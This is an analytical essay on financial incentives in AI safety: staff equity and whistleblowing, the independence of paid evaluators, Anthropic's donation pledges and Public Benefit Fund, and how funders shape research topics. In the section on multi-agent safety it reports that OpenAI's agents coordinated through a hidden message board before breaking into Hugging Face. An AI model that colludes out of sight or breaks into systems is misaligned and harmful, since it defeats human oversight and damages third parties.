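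Such agreements remained in use after 2024. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, too early for any of his shares to vest. Employees have to stay for six months before any do, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he announced his resignation and warned that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

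If his package matched OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, two more months of work would have earned him about $750,000 in shares. Giving that up is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It is also evidence against the suspicion that AI companies and their staff exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer, and the government intervention or industry-wide slowdown he wanted would probably have lowered their value too.

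Coxon's case provides little evidence about evaluators who keep quiet to protect their money. He trained new models and did not judge their safety, according to Reporter.gr, citing the Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere and told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to beat its rivals. He worried that competition would eventually force it to. He also had few shares at stake when he left. Someone with five years' worth might have found leaving much harder, and people who stay silent until their shares vest don't make the news.

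Critics do not always have to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger is a senior researcher at a company that often discusses such dangers in public, so a junior employee elsewhere might feel less free to speak up.

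A vesting schedule can encourage employees to stay silent at particular times. If no shares vest for the first six months, an employee with a worry in month five has a strong reason to wait until month six to raise it. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI has ended its six-month wait. OpenAI made the change as part of its competition for staff, but it also lets a new employee leave in month five with the shares she has earned so far, though she still gives up those that would have vested later.

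### Who should pay outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who owns no shares in the company may still depend on it for her next contract. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they check. Certain factories in the state had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 factories over two years.

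In the changed system, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated about a fifth of the measurements, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because they could no longer rely on a false report.

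Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the payment rules mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements.

Regulators could copy the central fund for AI more easily than the accuracy bonus, because a bonus requires someone to check the evaluator's judgement. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again the next day, and a second evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a known cyberattack. But she can't measure the chance that the model will cause a disaster in three years. When no one can check a judgement, a fixed fee at least avoids rewarding a favourable answer.

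METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they may be, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from staff at frontier companies. Its money comes from foundations and other donors, as well as government sources such as the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers normally charge for using their models, and it needs permission to examine unreleased models. A developer that disliked METR's findings could stop providing access.

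This independence makes recruiting harder. METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at frontier companies, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *Quick takes*. An evaluator who turns down $1.5 million a year in shares may be unusually committed, but if she hopes to accept such an offer next year, she already has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR could forbid staff to join a developer for a year after testing its models, but it would then have to offer higher salaries to attract people.

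Other evaluators are funded differently. The UK AI Security Institute uses public money, so its staff don't depend on contracts from developers, but ministers can change its budget or priorities. Apollo Research can sell its monitoring software to businesses other than frontier developers. With that income, losing one developer wouldn't ruin it, though a bad report about one might still frighten others away.

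In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, as Apollo recommends. Mowshowitz reports that the commitment remains in Anthropic's prospectus, while the company's broader proposals for slowing AI development depend on the rest of the industry. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman also urged companies to put egos and competition aside and hinted at a safety pact.

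A developer can promise to admit evaluators without settling who pays them. If the developer pays an embedded evaluator $600,000 a year and can replace her after each report, she may be no more independent than Gujarat's old auditors. A charity or government could pay her instead, but she would still spend every day with the developer's staff and might come to think like them. Moving evaluators between companies every year would weaken their loyalty to any one developer, but they would leave just as they had learned how its systems worked.

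Laws that require audits can still leave open who selects and pays the auditor. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed transparency bills in several states, including SB 315 in Illinois, before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided they were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. He bases this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

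The aviation agency is a mixed example because it lets manufacturers' own employees, who know the aircraft best, do much of its certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised this arrangement and described conflicts of interest among the Boeing staff involved. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by charging every frontier company a fee, choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from those fees, so that no company could dismiss an evaluator for recommending a delay. If five companies each paid $20 million a year, the fees could support 100 evaluators at $1 million each, including their computing costs.

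## Donation pledges by AI founders, employees and companies

Founders and early employees of AI companies already own shares, so a rule about future pay would leave most of their financial interest in place. They can instead pledge to donate some of what they gain from those shares. Some pledges are only a sentence on a website, while others are legally enforceable contracts.

### What a pledge commits people to

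The two best-known pledges are not legally binding. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010, which asks billionaires to promise more than half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who created what is now Coefficient Giving, signed that year, followed by Elon Musk in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024. Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped to found in 2009, asks people to give at least 10 per cent of their income until they retire to the organisations that can use it best.

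A Giving What We Can member who earns $150,000 in a year should give $15,000, so she can check every year whether she is keeping her pledge. A 45-year-old billionaire who signs the Giving Pledge could give nothing for forty years and still keep it by leaving enough to charity in his will.

American courts sometimes enforce a written pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money because of it. If someone promises only to support good causes in general, nobody has an obvious right to sue. Founders Pledge, a charity, avoids this problem by asking entrepreneurs to sign a binding agreement to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies.

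A gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable, but US law sets no deadline for the fund to pass the money on. A donor could put in $10 million this year, claim the tax deduction and recommend no grants for a decade.

Companies can also make pledges. Anthropic adds its own shares to those that employees donate, and has set aside more shares in a Public Benefit Fund. Under a Windfall Clause, a company would agree to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large.

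| Promise | Who makes it | What they promise | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge (Giving What We Can) | anyone with an income | at least 10 per cent of income each year | morally only |
| Giving Pledge | billionaires | more than half of their wealth, in life or by will | morally only |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | seven co-founders | 80 per cent of their equity | apparently morally only |
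| Gift to a donor-advised fund | any donor | money or shares already given | irrevocable, but with no deadline for grants |
| Anthropic's staff match | the company | one or three shares for each share donated | written terms, once the employee gives |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | the company | 5 per cent of its shares, possibly more later | the company owns the fund |
| Windfall Clause | a company | a share of extreme profits | by contract, if a company signs one |

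### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI developers pledge a share of any future profits before anyone knows which of them, if any, will make a fortune. The share owed would rise with a developer's profits, measured against world economic output, much as income tax rates rise with income.

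Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year. A clause might take nothing from a company's profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output ($120 billion), 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output ($120 billion to $1.2 trillion), and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output ($1.2 trillion to $12 trillion). A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or 8.5 per cent of its profits.

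Such a promise is cheap to make early. If a company sees a 1 per cent chance of owing that $171 billion in twenty years, and discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the promise costs it about $254 million today. In return, the company may win some goodwill from governments, the public and people it hopes to hire.

Keeping the promise would be much harder. A company nearing the threshold could spend more on expansion to report less profit, or move the profit to a business that hadn't signed. Its shareholders could also gain billions of dollars by renegotiating. OpenAI removed its limit on investors' returns, a similar promise, in 2025, long before it had any surplus to share. No frontier company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

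### The Anthropic founders' 80 per cent

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. At that price, the 80 per cent that the founders have promised to donate is worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. Vedomosti's summary of the prospectus (2026) lists between 232 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, which would make their combined pledge worth $108 billion to $114 billion.

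The pledge's value has since moved with Anthropic's share price, which fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Over those nine days, the value of the founders' unchanged pledge rose from about $100 billion to $170 billion.

The Associated Press says the 80 per cent applies to the founders' equity, while Fortune (2026) says it applies to their wealth. The difference matters when founders sell shares. Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) reports that each of them sold 3.38 million shares in the offering, for a total of $1.96 billion. About $1.57 billion of that, before tax, should eventually go to charity if the pledge covers all their wealth, but they could keep all of it if the pledge covers only the shares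 they still own.

The founders do not appear to have set a deadline or named the charities, and nobody seems able to make them pay. They could also donate every ordinary share they own without giving up control of the company, because they would keep their special voting share, which has no economic value of its own.

### How the staff match works

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, says the company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. The plan's terms, quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, apply the one-for-one rate to people whose offer letters are dated 17 May 2024 or later.

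Suppose an early employee pledges 1,000 vested shares and donates them when the price is $83. Anthropic adds 3,000, so charity receives 4,000 shares worth $332,000. At $126 a share, they would be worth $504,000. If a colleague hired in 2025 donates 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 1,000, so charity receives 2,000 shares, worth $166,000 at $83 a share or $252,000 at $126.

If the early employee had sold her 1,000 shares at $83 and paid 30 per cent tax on the proceeds, she would have kept $58,100. Charity gets about $5.70 for each dollar she gives up, before she claims a tax deduction for the gift.

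Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's other shareholders, because each new share the company issues slightly reduces their stake. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, about 3.3 per cent of the 16.9 billion shares that Protos counts.

TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of about $95, staff had pledged $23 billion and the company's match would add $53 billion. If both estimates are right, the company will give an average of 2.3 shares for each share staff give, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares belong to people whose pledges it matches three for one. Early employees have more to give because they received their shares when the company was worth far less.

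Some of this money has already been donated. Protos reports that employees donated shares in August 2026, and that Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million of its own, worth $2 billion. The employees must therefore have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on how many were matched at each rate.

Mowshowitz explains that the company's matching shares carry no votes until they are sold, when they become ordinary shares. Employees also have a separate class of shares that can't be sold and carry votes only on certain special matters. They receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who pledges more gains influence inside the company as well as a larger match.

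### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its public benefit fund on 18 October, about a month before its shares went on sale. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could then add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value, but it doesn't have to, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

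UA.News reports that the fund has received its 5 per cent, nearly 850 million shares, and that Anthropic measures the rise in the share price from the offering price. The first step is therefore at about $124.50, and the shares closed above that on 4 December. If one day's price is enough, the board may now add about 340 million shares, worth about $43 billion.

The fund may give to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations.

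The fund is legally a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity, so it can pay people a charity might not be allowed to help. But nobody outside Anthropic can require it to spend a minimum amount each year, as US law requires of a private foundation. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not published rules for who would run it or when it would pay. Dagens PS' *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* also said that new shares for the fund could dilute other investors.

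Anthropic compares the fund with the huge share awards that other companies give their executives. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. The fund can dilute shareholders' ownership as much as an executive award would, but its managers can't spend the money on anything they like, as an executive could.

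| Commitment | Approximate shares | Value at $83 | Value at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 per cent | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Staff pledges (TechCrunch's estimate) | 240 million | $20 billion | $31 billion |
| Shares reserved for the match | 550 million | $46 billion | $69 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | $107 billion |
| Total | 3 billion | $248 billion | $377 billion |

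The total is about 18 per cent of the company, close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20 per cent for all its public commitments. Nearly half of the total depends on seven people honouring their pledges.

### When the shares can be sold or given

Insiders usually have to wait to sell their shares after a company first goes public, so that they don't all sell at once. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results. After that they have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days to sell.

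According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 1.6 billion shares become available for sale in stages over the first 76 days, excluding the founders' shares. Up to 1.7 billion more follow Anthropic's annual results. Up to 3 billion are released after its results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first, so by mid-May at the latest.

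The restrictions explain why little of the money has reached charities. They give donors a valid reason to delay, but that reason will soon disappear. The founders already have cash from the shares they sold in the offering. Dario and Daniela Amodei also sold shares at $25.91 in a sale the company arranged for insiders in April.

### Does a pledge remove the profit motive?

A pledge reduces how much people keep, but they may still care about the part they give away. If a founder owns 240 million shares and the price rises by $10, his stake gains $2.4 billion. If he has pledged 80 per cent of it, he keeps $480 million of that gain. If he thinks the other $1.92 billion will save lives, he has another reason to want the price to rise.

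A simple formula compares someone's interest in a higher share price after a pledge with her interest before it:

interest = (1 − *g*) + *g* × *m* × *v*

Here *g* is the fraction of her shares she has pledged, *m* is the number of shares charity receives for each share she gives, and *v* is how much she values a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of her own. A result of 1 means the pledge has changed nothing.

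| Value she puts on a dollar for charity | Founder who pledges 80%, no match | Recent employee who pledges 50%, one-for-one match | Early employee who pledges 50%, three-for-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 cents | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 50 cents | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| $1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Someone who doesn't care about charity at all has much less reason to want a high share price after pledging, but such a person is unlikely to pledge. Because Anthropic's match is a promised number of shares, whatever they are worth, an early employee who values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents has more reason to want a high price after joining the programme than before. A pledge therefore does not make her a neutral judge of whether to delay a model.

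The very rich may be motivated more by the money they can give away than by the money they keep. A founder with $20 billion who gives away $16 billion still has $4 billion. Another $400 million would hardly change how he lives, but it could pay for a large research institute for years.

Donors who care about the size of their gifts need not become reckless, provided they weigh the lives a release might end against the lives their gifts would save. Suppose a dangerous release would raise Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent. At $83 a share, that would add $11.2 billion to the founders' gifts, enough to save about 2.2 million people if charities could save one life for every $5,000. A founder who cared only about saving lives would refuse the release if it raised the chance of killing all eight billion people by more than 0.03 percentage points, because it would then kill more people, on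 average, than the extra money would save.

Self-deception is more worrying. Founders can see the financial gain every day but have to guess how much risk a release adds, and expecting to do good with the money gives them a respectable reason to guess low. A founder who wanted the money only for personal luxuries might find it harder to believe that the release was right.

Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, gave up their private gain more completely. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, their spokesperson told the New York Times. They may still hope that the shares will rise, since that would give the nonprofit more money for its work.

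### Whether people keep their pledges

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, compared Forbes magazine's estimates of the wealth of billionaires who signed the pledge with public records of their gifts. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had almost quadrupled, without adjusting for inflation. Only one living couple from the 2010 group, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away more than half their wealth. Of the 22 American signers from any year who had died, 8 had kept the pledge.

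The figures for pledgers who have died are the fairer test, because living pledgers can still give in their wills. But only 22 of them had died, and gifts can be private or take years to leave an estate. The Giving Pledge called the report misleading and said it relied on incomplete data.

A billionaire can give generously and still grow richer. If his fortune earns 10 per cent a year and he then gives away 5 per cent of it each year, it will nearly double in fifteen years. This doesn't break his pledge, but he will have to give much faster at some point to fulfil it while he is alive. About 80 per cent of the 2010 signers' recorded gifts went to private foundations, which US law requires to spend only about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and much of that money has therefore yet to reach people who need it.

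In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can studied its own members, using the donations they recorded and surveys of what they would have given otherwise. Fewer members recorded donations as the years passed after they joined, but those who continued gave more, so the average per member did not fall. For example, if 100 members each give $5,000 in their first year and 50 of them each give $10,000 ten years later, charities receive the same amount in both years, although half of the members may have stopped giving.

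Some Giving What We Can members probably donate without recording it, so a missing record doesn't prove that a member has broken the pledge. Fewer than 1 per cent of donors supplied about half of the money recorded. The organisation estimated that each new pledge produced more than $20,000 for effective charities that they would not otherwise have received. That estimate relies on members' guesses about how much they would have given without the pledge, and Giving What We Can uses its results to help raise money.

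Experiments with smaller sums suggest that asking people to promise future donations can increase how much they give. Anna Breman's *Give More Tomorrow* (2011) reported on a Swedish charity's existing monthly donors. Asking them to agree to an increase starting in two months produced increases 32 per cent larger than asking for an immediate one. The charity collected the money automatically unless donors cancelled, whereas signatories of the Giving Pledge and the founders' pledge have to arrange their donations themselves.

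Some pledges are never paid, even small ones. James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia found in *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021) that thanking people who chose to pledge made them less likely to break their promise. A charity can easily do this for someone who has promised it $20, but a billionaire who hasn't named a charity has no particular organisation expecting his money.

People who made fortunes in tech are a closer comparison for Anthropic's founders than any of these donors. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to act more urgently because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects them to give quickly, though his company benefits when they do.

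### Why a revocable promise can still help

A founder can more easily make a public pledge while her shares are worth little, because promising 80 per cent of them doesn't change how she lives. If she backed out once they were worth billions, she would have to explain why to colleagues and journalists. Anthropic's donation match adds a stronger incentive, because an employee who doesn't donate her shares also loses the company's contribution.

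Pledges may also spread among colleagues, because a new employee who learns that half of her colleagues have joined the matching programme may come to see giving as normal. Nobody has measured this effect at Anthropic, and the generous match could explain the high participation just as well.

Donors can pay for AI safety work that customers and governments neglect. One per cent of the commitments, valued at the offering price, would be about $2.5 billion, more than four times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. But the donors may prefer other causes, and a founder could keep his pledge by giving the full 80 per cent to universities or children's hospitals.

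### Revocability and delay

Charities can lose money if they expand in anticipation of pledged donations that don't arrive. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to build up a supply of phones in case donations rise sharply. If a charity hires 50 people because it expects gifts from Anthropic staff, and the share price halves or the donors change their minds, it will have to lay them off. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. One of the movement's largest backers, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, went to prison for fraud.

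Whether donors should wait before giving is harder to judge. A donor who held $10 million of Anthropic shares at April's price of $25.91 would have had about $49 million by 4 December, almost five times as much to give. But nobody knew that in April, and an investor who expected the same of another AI company might have lost everything. Money is also less useful to AI safety if it comes too late. For example, a larger gift in 2035 would not help a project that could influence how companies train their models in 2027.

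A donor who is unsure when to give could split her shares, giving a third now, a third in two years and a third in five. Some of the money would then arrive early, and the rest could still grow. Other people could also check on each date whether she had kept her word.

### Reputation and private power

Donors win praise as soon as they announce a pledge, and their company may find it easier to recruit idealistic staff or persuade politicians to trust it. Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund shortly before asking investors for more than $80 billion. A company has to settle who owns its shares before it sells them, so the timing doesn't make the fund insincere, but the public should judge the fund by how much it pays out and to whom.

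Even donors who keep their promises gain great power over other people's lives. If the founders put $112 billion into foundations that spent 5 per cent a year, they would direct $5.6 billion annually without having to win a vote. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one of the founders plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Some people will welcome that choice and others will dislike it, but the public has no say in it.

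Higher taxes would let elected governments, rather than donors, decide how the money is spent. But governments can neglect foreigners, future generations and unpopular research, which is one reason to want private donors as well. When a donor helps build a risky technology and then chooses which of its harms to repair, however, the people who bear the risk have little influence over either decision.

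Donors could give up some of this control without giving less. They could let independent boards choose the grants, as Moskovitz and Tuna partly do through Coefficient Giving's staff, or give people cash to spend as they like. The Public Benefit Fund could reserve most of its board seats for people outside Anthropic and publish every payment. The founders could transfer a fixed number of shares each year to charities they don't control, starting when their own restrictions end.

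## How the source of money affects which problems are studied

A donor who lets a board decide on her grants still chooses the board's members, and biologists will fund different projects from computer scientists. Companies, customers, governments and universities have their own preferences. A researcher who needs $300,000 a year will usually study something that one of these funders wants to pay for, even if she thinks another problem matters more.

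### What each payer tends to fund

Frontier companies have most reason to fund methods that also improve their products. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three subjects, and did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to study them:

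- multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour

The count is now more than two years old, and it leaves out anything the companies kept secret.

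Customers of safety start-ups pay to catch faults that hurt them now, such as models disobeying instructions, which Apollo's Watcher looks for. They have little reason to pay for a study of what models might do in 2030.

Philanthropists can pay for that study, but they have their own preferences. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research areas, most of which involved experiments on existing language models. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, according to Manifund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, which no AI company is likely to fund.

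Governments tend to pay for work on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for tests that officials can use. They can also fund research that is likely to fail but could matter a lot if it works. ARIA, a British agency that funds such research, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on safety by design. But governments move slowly, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that the American and British AI safety institutes struggle to keep their staff.

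University researchers have more freedom to choose their questions, but they need results that journals and conferences will publish, and few can afford to train large models. An older count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which used a broad definition of safety, found about 30,000 papers related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 per cent of all AI papers.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. Language model safety and interpretability were among the largest technical specialities. No one appears to have published how much each kind of payer spends on each topic.

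### Why some topics lack money

A topic can lack money because nobody can sell the results, because funders doubt the idea, or because few people can do the work. If the only obstacle is that the results can't be sold, a new grant programme should attract strong applicants at once. If funders doubt the idea, they will turn away applicants whom other experts rate highly. If too few people can do the work, the programme will struggle to spend its budget.

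In 2024, companies seemed to have little commercial reason to study model organisms, because no customer wants a model built to deceive. Anthropic has nevertheless published several studies of them since then, some with outside researchers. Delaney and his colleagues probably underestimated companies' interest, because a company may want to know how its models could go wrong even if it can't sell the findings.

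Multi-agent safety had few customers when most people used one chatbot at a time, but businesses now run many agents together, which can cause new problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board before they broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A company with 1,000 agents has good reason to buy a monitor that would notice such a board, but less reason to pay for research on how its agents might clash with those of a rival or a foreign government, because nobody is responsible for that problem. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, does fund work on cooperation between advanced AI systems.

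Safety by design has all three problems. Nobody yet knows how to provide a mathematical guarantee for a modern language model, so nobody can sell one. Sceptics doubt that anyone can describe the world precisely enough to prove that a system will be safe in it. Few people are expert in both formal proof and machine learning. ARIA became the missing buyer, but its money couldn't immediately create more experts or settle the doubts.

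The case of corrigibility, or making AI systems accept correction, is less clear. The Corrigibility Research Fund drew more than 100 applicants in its first round, so many people want to work on the problem, but it supported only 8. The fund may have lacked money, or the other proposals may have been weak. A second panel could help distinguish these explanations by scoring the rejected proposals without knowing the first panel's views.

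### The price of a change in direction

Funders often assume that money will draw researchers to a neglected topic. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much money it takes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets many biomedical scientists propose their own projects, but it also holds competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each competition he studied offered roughly $2 million to $3 million.

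In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning NIH funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. He reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated how much funding it would take to get scientists to change direction. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the topic of a competition and looked at who chose to enter. If scientists stay out of a $3 million competition because its topic is far from their own, their absence is evidence of how much funding they would need to make the change. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change her research by 30 per cent.

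Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

At $4 million per researcher, Coefficient's $40 million call would have been enough to redirect only ten. AI researchers can probably change direction more cheaply than biologists, who may need new equipment, animals and staff. Someone who has tested image recognition systems can start testing language models on similar computers. But a one-year grant may still produce only one year of papers, after which the researcher returns to her old subject. Training students may be cheaper, because they have no established research programme to abandon.

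Funders also decide how much early failure to tolerate. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. At the time, the institute chose people instead of projects, gave them renewable five-year terms, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. If it didn't renew someone's funding, it phased it out gradually. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for work described in advance, and was harder to renew if the project failed.

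The economists compared the institute's scientists with 393 others who had won prizes early in their careers and typically relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the institute's scientists, and measured how each group's output changed over time. The institute's support increased the number of papers its scientists published by 39 per cent, and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Its scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks.

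The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them prestige and generous funding as well as time. The institute's patience may therefore explain only part of the difference. Still, the study is a reason to offer long grants for uncertain work such as safety by design, which customers and investors are unlikely to support for five years without results.

### Dependence on one funder

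Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 per cent of the philanthropic money that Manifund counted for 2025. Its grants are also much larger than those of most other funders.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
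| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

These figures come from the July 2026 edition of Manifund's directory, except for the averages, which are calculated from the others. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient did, with 1.5 per cent of the money.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration:

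*N* = 1 / (*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + … )

*N* would be 10 if there were ten equal funders. It is about 1.8 for the 2025 figures, although the directory lists eight organisations that gave money that year. It rises to about 2.6 in the directory's projections for 2026, mainly because Longview grows and the OpenAI Foundation joins the funders.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a small global health fund, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving would do more good than doubling Coefficient's size. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. One programme officer's decision can largely determine whether a group survives, and often no other funder could take over as its main supporter. Lewars acknowledges that he could profit if donors take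 his advice.

Institutes that try to please their main funder can also hide good ideas from it. Suppose an institute has two proposals and thinks Coefficient will like only one. If it submits only that one, Coefficient never gets the chance to reconsider its preferences. If 50 institutes do the same, Coefficient may conclude that nobody in the field wants to try anything else.

A large donor can also stop funding a topic for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, withdrew from several small areas, reportedly including research on whether AI systems could have interests of their own. Longview now has a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, so researchers on that topic can apply to other funders.

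Coefficient has said that it can typically point other donors to AI safety projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the least valuable ones it makes. If that is right, Good Ventures, a very large donor, is leaving some of the best opportunities to others.

### How many funders should there be?

More funders make it more likely that somebody will support a good project, but also that somebody will support a harmful one. This would be true, for example, if each funder independently approved a good project 60 per cent of the time and a harmful one 5 per cent of the time.

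| Funders and rule | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 funder | 60% | 5% |
| 3 funders, any one can pay | 94% | 14% |
| 5 funders, any one can pay | 99% | 23% |
| 15 funders, any one can pay | almost 100% | 54% |
| 5 funders, at least two must approve | 91% | 2% |

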